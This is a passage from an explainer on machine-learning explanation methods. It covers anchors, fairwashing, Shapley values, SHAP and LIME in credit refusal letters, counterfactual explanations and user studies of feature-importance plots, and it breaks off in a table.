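Here *b* is the opaque model, *c* is the surrogate, and the sum counts the cases *x* in a set *X* on which they agree. If they agree on 900 of 1,000 defendants, the fidelity is 0.9. A high score doesn't guarantee faithfulness. For example, if older defendants usually have more priors, a surrogate could use age where the model uses priors and still agree with the model most of the time.

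An **anchor** is a rule for a single decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Anchors* (2018) as a condition that is nearly always enough to fix the model's prediction, whatever the other inputs are. *MAnchors* (2025) formally defines two measures of an anchor, precision and coverage. **Precision** is the probability that the model gives the same prediction for another case that meets the rule. **Coverage** is the share of all cases that meet the rule.

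Suppose an opaque model labels a 26-year-old man with five priors as high risk, and the court has 1,000 other cases to compare him with.

| Candidate rule | Cases that meet it | Of those, high risk | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 priors | 250 | 210 | 84% | 25% |
| More than 3 priors, under 30 | 80 | 76 | 95% | 8% |
| More than 3 priors, under 30, male | 50 | 49 | 98% | 5% |

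The user sets a minimum precision, and the algorithm looks for the rule with the widest coverage that reaches it. With a minimum of 95 per cent, the second rule is the anchor. The algorithm estimates precision by running the model on samples that meet the rule, so the rule reaches the minimum with high probability, but not with certainty. Precision measures agreement with the model, not with reality, so an anchor can have high precision even if the model is wrong about young men with many priors.

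This anchor leaves out 92 per cent of defendants. Demanding more precision usually reduces coverage further. *ReasonX* (2026), which introduces a rival method using a surrogate tree, averaged results over 100 test cases and found that stricter anchors covered fewer cases. Its own method produced rules that were more precise and more general but longer, and it sometimes returned no rule because the tree's confidence about the case was too low. The anchors software always returned something, but the Alan Turing Institute warns that it may not find a suitable rule if the model is complicated or the required precision is too high. The anchors method also has to divide continuous inputs into bands, which creates arbitrary thresholds like the 21st birthday in the CORELS list.

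Anchors for the same model can contradict each other. One might be "if more than three priors, then high risk" and another "if over 50, then low risk". A 55-year-old with five priors meets both conditions. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the original experiments on income, loan and reoffending data with four kinds of model, and found such conflicts in all three datasets.

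*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) raises a more basic objection. Suppose someone has seen a model's predictions for a sample of cases and then receives an anchor with 95 per cent precision. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, the anchor rules out nothing about how it treats the sampled cases or any other particular case, because whatever the model does there could fall within the remaining 5 per cent. An anchor with perfect precision is informative, and so is an imperfect one if the reader knows that the tree is shallow. This is a worst case, and real models rarely behave this way, but it means that an anchor's usefulness depends on assumptions about the model that aren't part of the anchor.

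### Choosing the surrogate that looks fair

A surrogate with imperfect fidelity can also be used to deceive. Suppose a model flags 60 of 100 Black defendants and 40 of 100 white defendants, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that flags six fewer Black defendants and six more white defendants shows a gap of only 8 points, yet its fidelity is 94 per cent because it disagrees with the model about only 12 of the 200 people.

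In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed that a company could search for such surrogates systematically. They defined **fairwashing** as creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. They modified CORELS to also penalise the gap between groups, generated 50 rule lists for each setting, kept those with at most half the opaque model's gap, and from these picked the one with the highest fidelity.

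On the Florida data, the opaque model, a random forest, had a 17-point gap between racial groups. The chosen rule list had an 8-point gap and a fidelity of 74.8 per cent. An auditor ought to reject a description that is wrong about one person in four. But on census data about income, the method reduced the gap between men and women from 13 points to 5.8 with a fidelity of 90.8 per cent, and an auditor would find that description much harder to object to.

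The same trick works for individuals. The researchers took 285 Black defendants from the Florida data who had received an unfavourable prediction and whose most similar cases showed a gap of more than five points. For every defendant, they found a rule list that gave the same prediction as the model and had at most half the gap. A defendant could therefore receive an explanation that matched the decision but understated the gap among similar cases.

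In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested whether auditors could detect fairwashing. They used logistic regression to build surrogates less than half as unfair as the models being explained. Fidelity stayed above 81 per cent on the Florida data and at or above 90 per cent on three other datasets, close to that of surrogates built without trying to look fairer. It also stayed high for new people and other models, so checking the explanation against a fresh sample wouldn't expose the fairwashing.

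One proposed check is to calculate how fair or unfair a high-fidelity surrogate could be. If the range is wide, the fairness of the surrogate a company presents is weak evidence about the model's fairness. A more direct check is to measure the gap between groups in the model's own decisions. This requires no explanation, but the company must hand over those decisions. When a rule list is itself the model, as with CORELS, there is no separate description to manipulate.

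### What people do with rules

In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, anchors helped people predict a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort than linear explanations, which give each input a weight. Later results have been mixed.

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked 90 people without diabetes to imagine having type 1 diabetes and deciding whether to take more or less insulin than usual. A fictitious system gave advice based on factors such as sleep, exercise and temperature. One group saw a rule with each piece of advice, along the lines of "the temperature is below 10 degrees, so take less; above 30 degrees, the advice would have been a normal dose". A second group saw two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which different advice had. A third group saw no explanation. The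 researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the study tests the idea of rules rather than a particular method for generating them.

In the first experiment, 45 people went through 18 practice situations, then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules were better at naming the factor, although the group without explanations was already right nearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. People who had seen rules were not significantly better at predicting the advice, which is the forward simulation test. They felt that they understood the system better, but how well people thought they understood it was unrelated to how well they did.

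In the second experiment, the advice was wrong a third of the time, and another 45 people learned this from feedback during practice. They then made 30 decisions with the advice. People given rules or examples followed the advice more often than people given the advice alone, but neither group made significantly more correct decisions. van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong. They didn't report agreement with right and wrong advice separately, so the size of the over-reliance is unclear. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate improvement in decisions.

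Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, ran a much larger test, with 340 people recruited online. Two neural networks classified wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six attributes each. Participants learned about a network from a surrogate, which was a decision tree, a set of weights to multiply by the attributes and add up, or a mixture of the two. The researchers chose cases on which each surrogate matched the network 90 per cent of the time.

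Participants first predicted the network's output for 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation on the screen and sometimes from memory. People given the tree did much better when they could see it. Their accuracy for mushrooms was 78.7 per cent with the tree visible and 63.9 per cent without it, and for wine it was 74.8 and 63.9 per cent. People given weights did about as well either way, which suggests that weights are easier to remember.

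Which form worked better depended on the data. When people could see the explanation, they scored higher on mushrooms with the tree (78.7 per cent) than with the weights (65.6 per cent). When they worked from memory, they scored higher on wine with the weights (72.3 per cent) than with the tree (63.9 per cent). Rawshan and colleagues attribute this partly to the mushroom data, in which the attributes have a less linear effect on the answer. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. Everyone saw explanations in some trials, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without any. It also excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the results describe people who could already read the explanations.

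Participants then took a harder test, counterfactual simulation, in which they had to change one attribute so that the network's output changed. For wine, people given weights succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time and people given the tree 26.8 per cent. The difference for mushrooms was not significant.

The tree's exact thresholds were the surrogate's and differed from the network's, so the tree was less suited to this task than it might seem. In the researchers' computer simulation of how participants reasoned, moving a wine's attribute just past a threshold in the tree seldom changed the network's output, though larger changes did so more often. A surrogate can agree with a model on nine cases in ten and still be a poor guide to what would change the model's decision.

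## Credit refusals explained by ranked factors

American lenders must give their reasons when they refuse credit. Many rank a model's inputs by importance and list the top few in a letter to the applicant. In most other industries, only the engineers who built the model see such rankings.

### What lenders have to disclose

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes official comments on the regulation. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must disclose the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it actually scored. This holds even if the applicant can't see what a factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with repaying a loan. The comment sets no maximum but advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender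 doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short. It isn't enough to cite internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score, as the trade association America's Credit Unions points out in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

The bureau later issued two circulars about algorithms. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022), it took the position that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. A 2023 circular added that lenders may not tick the nearest item on a sample form if it isn't the real reason. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", as quoted in America's Credit Unions'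 *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but said that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime. The circulars interpreted the Act and Regulation B, which still require specific and accurate reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

In the European Union, the main duty to explain credit refusals comes from data protection law. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. The company told her little more than that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and what it told her suggested that her credit was good. A Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive her data, the formula, her value on each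 factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the calculation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula doesn't satisfy this requirement, because most people couldn't understand it. The judges added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that if the company believes an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

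That right concerns decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, which can include cases where an employee makes the final decision. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring. The Act as a whole began to apply on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions in the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). However, the amendments postponed the rules that classify credit scoring systems as high-risk, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives their new start date as 2 December 2027. Article 86 therefore formally applies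 now, but a refused borrower may be unable to use it until then. The high-risk rules will not apply to private lenders' systems already on the market by that date unless their design changes significantly.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

A lender with an additive model can read off what each input contributed to an applicant's score. Other models don't produce separate contributions, so the lender has to calculate them afterwards. The usual choice is **Shapley values**, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In credit scoring, the method divides among the inputs the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

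Suppose the average score is 620 and an applicant scores 550. The lender would expect a score of 600 if it knew only her debt, and 590 if it knew only her missed payments. How much of the 70-point gap is due to each fact depends on which one the lender learns first.

| Order | Effect of debt | Effect of missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then missed payments | 620 to 600: −20 | 600 to 550: −50 |
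| Missed payments, then debt | 590 to 550: −40 | 620 to 590: −30 |
| Average | −30 | −40 |

Debt and missed payments together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, so each appears to lower it more when added second. The Shapley value averages each factor's effect over both orders. Debt contributes −30 points and missed payments −40, which add up to the 70-point gap.

With *p* inputs in a set *F*, the value for input *i* is

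φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that doesn't contain *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the score the lender would expect if it knew only the inputs in *S*, and the second bracket is the change in that expected score when it also learns *i*. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, every share is one half.

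*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) sets out the main argument for this method. Once *v* and the baseline are suitably chosen, Shapley values are the only additive contributions with three properties. The contributions sum to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. An absent input gets zero. If a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every group, that input's contribution doesn't fall. These properties are sensible, but the lender must still decide what it "would expect" when it knows only some of the facts, and most of the disputes below come from that decision.

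### From estimates to a letter

An exact calculation covers every group of inputs, and 30 inputs form more than a billion groups. **SHAP**, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, makes the calculation practical. The usual version tries only a sample of the groups. To estimate *v*(*S*), it keeps the applicant's own values for the inputs in *S*, fills in the rest from a background set of other people, and averages the model's scores for these composite applicants. A faster version for models made of decision trees does the calculation exactly, but for one definition of *v*.

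**LIME**, an earlier method by the researchers who later introduced anchors, generates fictional applicants who differ slightly from the real one and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the fictional applicants closest to the real one. The weights in this sum are the explanation, and the sum is a surrogate for the model near that one applicant. In LIME's simplest form, the weights are slopes that show how quickly the score changes as an input changes, whereas SHAP values show how much of the score's gap from the baseline each input accounts for.

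According to Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, lenders typically then rank the inputs by their SHAP or LIME scores, take the highest few, and automatically convert them into standard phrases called **reason codes**. Our applicant's letter would list her missed payments and then her debt, but not the numbers or the fact that the two made each other worse.

### Whom the applicant is compared with

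Another lender uses a formula simple enough to check by hand. Applicants get one point for every $1,000 of income and lose 20 points for each missed payment, and the lender lends to anyone who scores at least 55. An applicant who earns $30,000 and has missed two payments scores −10.

| Compared with | Their average income | Their average missed payments | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payments |
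|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $40,000 | 1 | −10 | −20 |
| Approved applicants | $70,000 | 0.5 | −40 | −30 |

Missed payments are the main reason for his low score when he is compared with all applicants, but income is the main reason when he is compared with approved applicants. The model and his application are the same in both rows, and both calculations are correct. The first explains why he scored below the typical applicant, and the second why he scored below people who got credit.

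In the US, the CFPB lets lenders compare the applicant either with people at or slightly above the passing score or with everyone who applied. (The approved applicants in the table average 60 points, just above the pass mark.) Two lenders with the same model could therefore lawfully give the same applicant different leading reasons. With only two inputs, both would still appear in the letter, but with 40, changing the comparison could push an input out of the top four. A lender could also choose the comparison that keeps an embarrassing factor out of the letter.

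The comparison with approved applicants is better for someone who wants to know why he didn't get a loan, but it doesn't give him a target. An average can be a value that no applicant could have, such as half a missed payment, and he could get the loan without resembling the average borrower.

### Inputs that move together

When SHAP fills in missing inputs with other people's values, it can produce applicants who couldn't exist, such as somebody who earns $15,000 a year and pays $4,000 a month on a mortgage. The model's training data included nobody like this, so its score for them may be meaningless, but SHAP still uses that score in the explanation.

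The alternative is to fill the gaps only with values that plausibly go with what the lender already knows, but this can blame an input that the model never uses. Suppose applicants' credit limits follow their incomes exactly, and the model uses income but ignores the limit. One applicant's income puts his score 10 points below average. The lender can work out his income from his credit limit, so learning the limit first lowers the expected score by 10, while learning it after income changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives the limit a Shapley value of −5. Income also gets −5, so half the blame falls on the limit.

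*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers showing that the conditional version of SHAP can give a nonzero attribution to an input the model ignores. This is a serious problem for American lenders, because Regulation B requires the reasons for a refusal to relate to factors actually scored. A letter that listed the credit limit as a reason would be false if the model ignored it. The version with impossible applicants is safer in this respect, since it always gives zero to an input the model ignores.

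Correlated inputs also make rankings unstable when a lender retrains its model. One version might rely on income and the next, just as accurate, on the credit limit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts income above the credit limit for the first model and below it for the second. A stable ranking is the same for both models. A complete ranking must place one input above the other, so if it is also stable, it will be unfaithful to one of the models. The proof takes four lines, and the paper includes a version checked by computer in the proof language Lean.

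The paper also works out which compromises remain possible, and recommends a method called DASH for those that use an ensemble, or collection of models. DASH makes sense for a researcher who wants to know which inputs predict default in general. It is less useful for a refusal letter, because the reasons have to be true of the particular model used to make the decision. The lender will have to accept that its reasons may change after retraining, even for someone whose finances and score have stayed the same.

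### When the methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six methods of ranking inputs by importance, including LIME and SHAP, on several kinds of data, including German credit records. One of their measures of agreement is the share of top inputs that two methods have in common. If SHAP's top four are missed payments, debt, income and account age, and LIME's are debt, missed payments, recent enquiries and housing, the agreement is 50 per cent. A stricter measure counts an input only if both methods give it the same rank, which puts the agreement between these two lists at zero.

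The methods often disagreed, and the data scientists the researchers interviewed had no principled way to choose between them. The 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues found that many practitioners still choose for convenience.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the example with the simple formula, LIME's slopes are 1 point per $1,000 and −20 points per missed payment, whoever else applies. SHAP multiplies those slopes by how far the applicant is from the average on each factor. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Other disagreements arise because the methods consider different ranges of inputs around the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a result by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), who proved that every method of this type, including SHAP, has some neighbourhood in which its explanation doesn't match the model.

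This defence works for engineers, who can decide what they want to know and pick a method to suit. An applicant gets a list of reasons without being told what question the method was meant to answer. The CFPB permits various methods, so the lender chooses, and the applicant cannot find out whether another reasonable choice would have produced different reasons.

### Models that recognise the test

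LIME and SHAP analyze a model by feeding it invented applicants, who often look unlike real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. The company builds a discriminatory model for real applicants and a harmless one for invented applicants. It then trains a third model to tell the two kinds of applicant apart and uses it to choose which of the first two models to run.

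When a real person applies, the discriminatory model makes the decision. When LIME or SHAP is used to explain that decision, nearly all of its queries go to the harmless model, so the explanation describes that model. The discriminatory model decided by gender in the German credit data and by race in the Florida reoffending data. The researchers could make both methods produce innocent-looking explanations, although LIME was generally easier to fool.

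Inventing more realistic applicants is a partial remedy. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) found that better sampling made the trick harder, because the company's detector could less easily separate the real cases from the invented ones. An auditor with access to the code could look for the detector. As with misleading surrogate rules, an auditor could also ignore the explanation and compare the decisions that men and women received.

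The attack proves that a reassuring importance chart isn't evidence of fairness when the company under suspicion controls the model. It seems less dangerous to ordinary applicants than the choice of baseline, because a lender has to commit fraud to build a second model but can choose a favourable comparison group by following the official comment.

### Why a ranking is poor advice

When an explanation ranks low income as the main reason for a refusal, it doesn't follow that earning a little more would help, although a person who reads it will probably assume so. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this for any method whose contributions sum to the gap between the model's output and a baseline, and which treats each input separately when the model adds up separate effects. SHAP has both properties.

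An applicant who wants to know how a small change in income would affect his score can't learn it from SHAP, even if income is the model's only input. Suppose he earns $30,000 and scores 30, and the lender compares him with someone who earns $60,000 and scores 60. SHAP gives income a contribution of −30, the difference between the two scores, regardless of how the score changes between those incomes. A small pay rise would help him if the score rises steadily from $30,000 to $60,000, but hurt him if it falls until $35,000 and then rises steeply.

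The general result limits how well anyone can use contributions to choose between two possibilities, such as whether a higher income raises or lowers the score. A test has some chance of being right on the least favourable model of each kind. These two chances add up to 2 for a perfect test and 1 for a coin flip, and the theorem shows that no test based only on the contributions can exceed 1.

The proof requires a flexible class of models, such as neural networks, and a baseline that includes people outside the neighbourhood. It doesn't apply to linear models, where the sign of the slope shows whether raising an input raises the output. It is also a worst-case result, so explanations of real models might be more reliable. The researchers therefore trained ten small neural networks on each of five tables of data, including one on credit approvals, and used SHAP to predict whether raising or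 lowering an input would increase the output. They checked the predictions by varying the input by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP's accuracy was close to that of guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only the immediate neighbourhood sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

One purpose of American refusal letters is to help people get credit next time, but a reader has no reason to suspect that the first item on the list may be useless for that. SHAP's mathematics can fairly be defended, since it correctly divides up a difference from a baseline, and one could say it was never meant to give advice on getting credit. The letters can arguably be defended too, because Regulation B requires the principal reasons for a refusal, not a way to reverse it.

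Cheon and colleagues examined whether this problem, which they call "reasons without recourse", occurs in lending. For one applicant whom a boosted-tree model had refused, the top four SHAP inputs included age, which he couldn't change, and use of existing credit, which wouldn't have altered the decision if he had changed it. Changing any one of the four alone couldn't have got him a loan, but changing either his monthly income or his number of credit lines could have. In their wider study of lending, they found that standard methods highlight inputs that people can't change and inputs that wouldn't alter the decision. This is useful independent evidence because Bilodeau and colleagues' proof doesn't strictly cover boosted trees, whose scores move in steps.

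A proposed alternative is a **responsiveness score**, the share of possible changes to one input that would lead to approval. In one example, the applicant is 24 and has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the score for loans is two thirds. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0. A refusal letter would list only inputs that score above zero. If every input scores zero, the lender knows that the applicant either needs to change several things at once or can't get a loan whatever she does.

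For the man with the simple formula, missed payments were the main reason for his low score compared with all applicants. But removing both from his record would only raise his score from −10 to 30, still well short of 55, so missed payments have a responsiveness of zero.

A responsiveness score also simplifies, because it treats a change of one loan and a change of three as equally likely and considers one input at a time. Its great advantage is that the lender runs the model on the changed application to find out what would happen. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach. In their example with ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect over 90 per cent of the inputs that mattered, with no false alarms. An ordinary credit model can complete that many runs quickly.

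### Stating what would have changed the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that companies tell people what would have produced a different outcome. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their behaviour to get a better one. They argued that a company could provide such explanations without publishing its model.

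Their method looks for an altered application *x*′ that minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *f* is the model, *y*′ is the score the applicant needs, and *d* is the distance from the real application *x*. The weight λ increases until the altered application gets close enough to the required score. To compare dollars with missed payments, the researchers divide the change in each input by how much it typically varies. They measure this by the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of applicants from the middle one.

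The man who scored −10 and needs 55 could reach the pass mark by earning $65,000 more, or by having no missed payments and earning $25,000 more. Suppose missed payments typically vary by 1.

| Change | Distance if incomes typically vary by $10,000 | Distance if they vary by $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $65,000 more income | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| No missed payments and $25,000 more income | 4.5 | 2.8 |

The method selects the combined change if incomes are similar and the pay rise if they vary widely. With a counterfactual explanation, the lender doesn't have to choose whom to compare the applicant with, but still has to choose how to measure distance, and that choice can reverse the answer just as the choice of baseline can.

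Even so, he learns much more from either sentence than from the ranked list. Each gives amounts and is true of the model that refused him, because the lender has checked it by running that model. Each also shows that he is far from approval, which "missed payments" and "income" do not. The EU judges' suggestion that such information might be sufficient is sensible.

A single counterfactual leaves out other ways to get the loan, one of which may be easier for the applicant. It may also ignore what else would change with the input. Cheon and colleagues give the example of waiting for a longer account history, which also makes the applicant older, and the model may use age too. The lender may have replaced the model by the time he applies again. Unless the lender promises to honour the old terms, the counterfactual describes only what would have changed the earlier decision.

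A counterfactual might also fail to expose a mistake or discrimination. A counterfactual about income could be accurate even if the model also marked the applicant down for his neighbourhood. If the missed payments belonged to someone with the same name, he might never learn that the lender had counted them. A list of the factors scored gives him something to dispute, if the list is accurate and the objectionable factor is among the top four. A refusal letter should therefore contain both the list and a counterfactual. The CFPB's comment doesn't prevent an American lender from adding a counterfactual to its principal reasons.

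## Tests of people reading feature-importance plots

Data scientists use feature-importance plots to look for faults in a model before anyone relies on it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how well this works by planting faults for data scientists to find (*Interpreting Interpretability*, 2020).

### Data scientists and planted faults

The researchers interviewed six data scientists about problems they often faced at work, then built those problems into census data from 1994. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data, a trained model and a set of plots. Five had SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model, and six had the curves of an additive model, the kind Caruana used for pneumonia.

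One of the faults the researchers planted imitated the common practice of replacing missing ages with the average. They changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 250 people in the data really are 38 and 80 of them (32 per cent) are high earners. If another 240 high earners are given the same age, the share rises to 320 out of 490, or 65 per cent. The model learns that people aged exactly 38 are unusually likely to be high earners, and the plot for age has a sharp spike at 38.

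| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve a model | 8 of 11 |
| False ages of 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Education included twice, which splits its importance | 3 of 11 |
| "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate categories | 1 of 11 |

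The first two problems call for general experience more than skill with plots. The other four left signs in the plots. Participants noticed these problems on only 11 of 44 possible occasions, even though the researchers counted any mention of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Participants still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

Some participants saw the spike at 38 and explained it away. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the ages, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test was bound to agree, because it used the same faulty data as the model. The plot was faithful to a model that had learned from false ages. Several participants also trusted the tools because they were popular, including one who admitted not fully understanding what SHAP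 values were.

### Charts with the wrong labels

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the labels on the importance charts so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most.

People with the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion than people with the correct charts, and they rated the model about as ready for use. About two thirds of all participants thought it was ready. One person with scrambled labels worked through the chart for a college-educated, married man in full-time work and decided that it made "actual sense". Another, who had the correct charts, reasoned that widowed people earn more because they inherit assets.

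Only 5.6 per cent of participants accurately described the axis that shows each input's score for charts of single predictions, and only 1.9 per cent did so for charts of the whole model. About half misunderstood the axis entirely, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions. Someone who makes that mistake with a loan model could read an input's contribution of −30 points as a predicted score of −30.

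Some respondents may have been careless. The researchers recruited partly through social media, paid everyone $20, and discarded 56 of the 253 responses, mostly for gibberish or repeated text. Inattention can't explain everything, though, because people with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use.

People also read the additive model's curves more accurately and with less effort than the SHAP plots. This result favours transparent models, although Caruana was one of the researchers and the two groups looked at different models.

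Neither part of the study included people without plots, so it can't show whether the plots helped or did harm. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues made that comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), asking 119 practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. One group had only ordinary programming tools, two also had fixed plots (additive curves or SHAP), and two had interactive dashboards. People with fixed plots spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without, and their answers were 17 per cent less accurate. The dashboards took more effort and didn't solve the problem.

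The researchers think that people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough. Their example is a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Suppose it predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived, and someone is asked what change would reverse the prediction. Lowering her fare to $10 would reverse it, but raising her age to 70 would not, because of her first-class ticket. Someone who sees the plot for age may still choose 70, because the plot shows that older passengers were less likely to survive. Without the plot, a person has to investigate and may discover that lowering the fare works.

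### What a chart leaves unstated

Lay readers are even less likely to know what a chart omits. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw explanations of models that predicted disease risk from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). The models were logistic regressions or small decision trees, so the researchers could be sure every explanation was faithful.

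The explanations took four forms. Feature importance was a bar chart for the whole model. A decision surface mapped how one person's prediction would change as two inputs varied and the rest stayed fixed. A counterfactual gave a change that would have led to a low-risk result. The fourth form was the model's own structure, either an equation or a tree.

Participants saw two statements with each explanation and could mark each one as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation showed whether one statement was true or false. The other statement was about something the explanation didn't cover, so the right answer was always "cannot infer".

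One of the bar charts, for a logistic regression, shows why this is hard. Glucose had the longest bar, so people could confirm that it was the most important input. The statement about unstated content was that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. Nobody can tell this from the chart, because the researchers calculated the bars from the size of each weight and dropped the plus or minus sign. Take two invented models with only these inputs:

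| | Weight on BMI | Weight on insulin | Bars | Effect of raising both by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | +0.6 | +0.3 | 67% and 33% | Score rises by 0.9 |
| Second model | −0.6 | +0.3 | 67% and 33% | Score falls by 0.3 |

The charts for the two models are identical, but the statement is true of the first and false of the second.

The table below shows how often people were right. For unstated content, the 39 per cent figure comes directly from the paper, and the approximate figures are inferred from its significance tests.

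| Explanation | Correct on stated content | Correct on unstated content |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model's structure | 50% | about 27% |

People given feature-importance charts scored much better than chance (33 per cent, with three possible answers) on questions about what the chart showed, and clearly worse than chance on questions about what it didn't show.

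Among people who saw the bar chart, those who wrongly answered true or false to the unstated question were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". The same was true for the model's structure. For stated content, though, the people who answered correctly were more confident. People who got all four questions about stated content right did no better on unstated content than the rest.

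Some of these errors may not come from misreading the chart. Most people have heard that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, so participants may have answered from general knowledge, and they may have been right about the model. But general knowledge is a poor substitute for the missing sign. In the pneumonia model, asthma lowered the predicted risk. A chart like this one would have shown asthma as an ordinary bar, and a doctor would naturally have assumed that it raised the risk.

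The answer format probably lowered the scores as well, because people tend to assume that a test question has a definite answer. Participants chose "cannot infer" for about 1.9 of their eight statements, although it was correct for four. They chose it for roughly 28 per cent of the statements where it was right and 19 per cent of those where it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished between the two kinds of statement.

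Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest are also the most misleading. The best evidence comes from showing people the same statement with the decision surface and with the counterfactual. It said that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors for this person, but neither explanation gave this information. More people wrongly accepted the statement with the decision surface, which they had rated as easier to understand. However, people confused by the counterfactual may simply have chosen "cannot infer" more often, both for this statement and for the one the counterfactual did support. That would raise their score on the first and lower it on the second.

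About 61 per cent of readers failed to see that a counterfactual doesn't rank the inputs, so a borrower who is refused credit and learns that £4,000 less debt would have been enough may conclude that debt was the main reason. The 53 per cent on stated content may slightly understate how well readers understood counterfactuals, because one statement was that a glucose level of 160 and a BMI of 35 would not have changed the result, when the explanation gave 150 and 30 as values that would. This follows only if no smaller change would have worked.

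### Does a more faithful explanation help more?

All the explanations in that experiment were faithful, so better algorithms wouldn't have prevented the mistakes. Many post hoc explanations are only partly faithful, and researchers put much of their effort into making them score higher on faithfulness. In the experiment where people used heat maps to predict how an AI would classify wiggly curves, Baer and colleagues tested whether higher scores help readers.

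| Share of the highlighted area on the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who could name the AI's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
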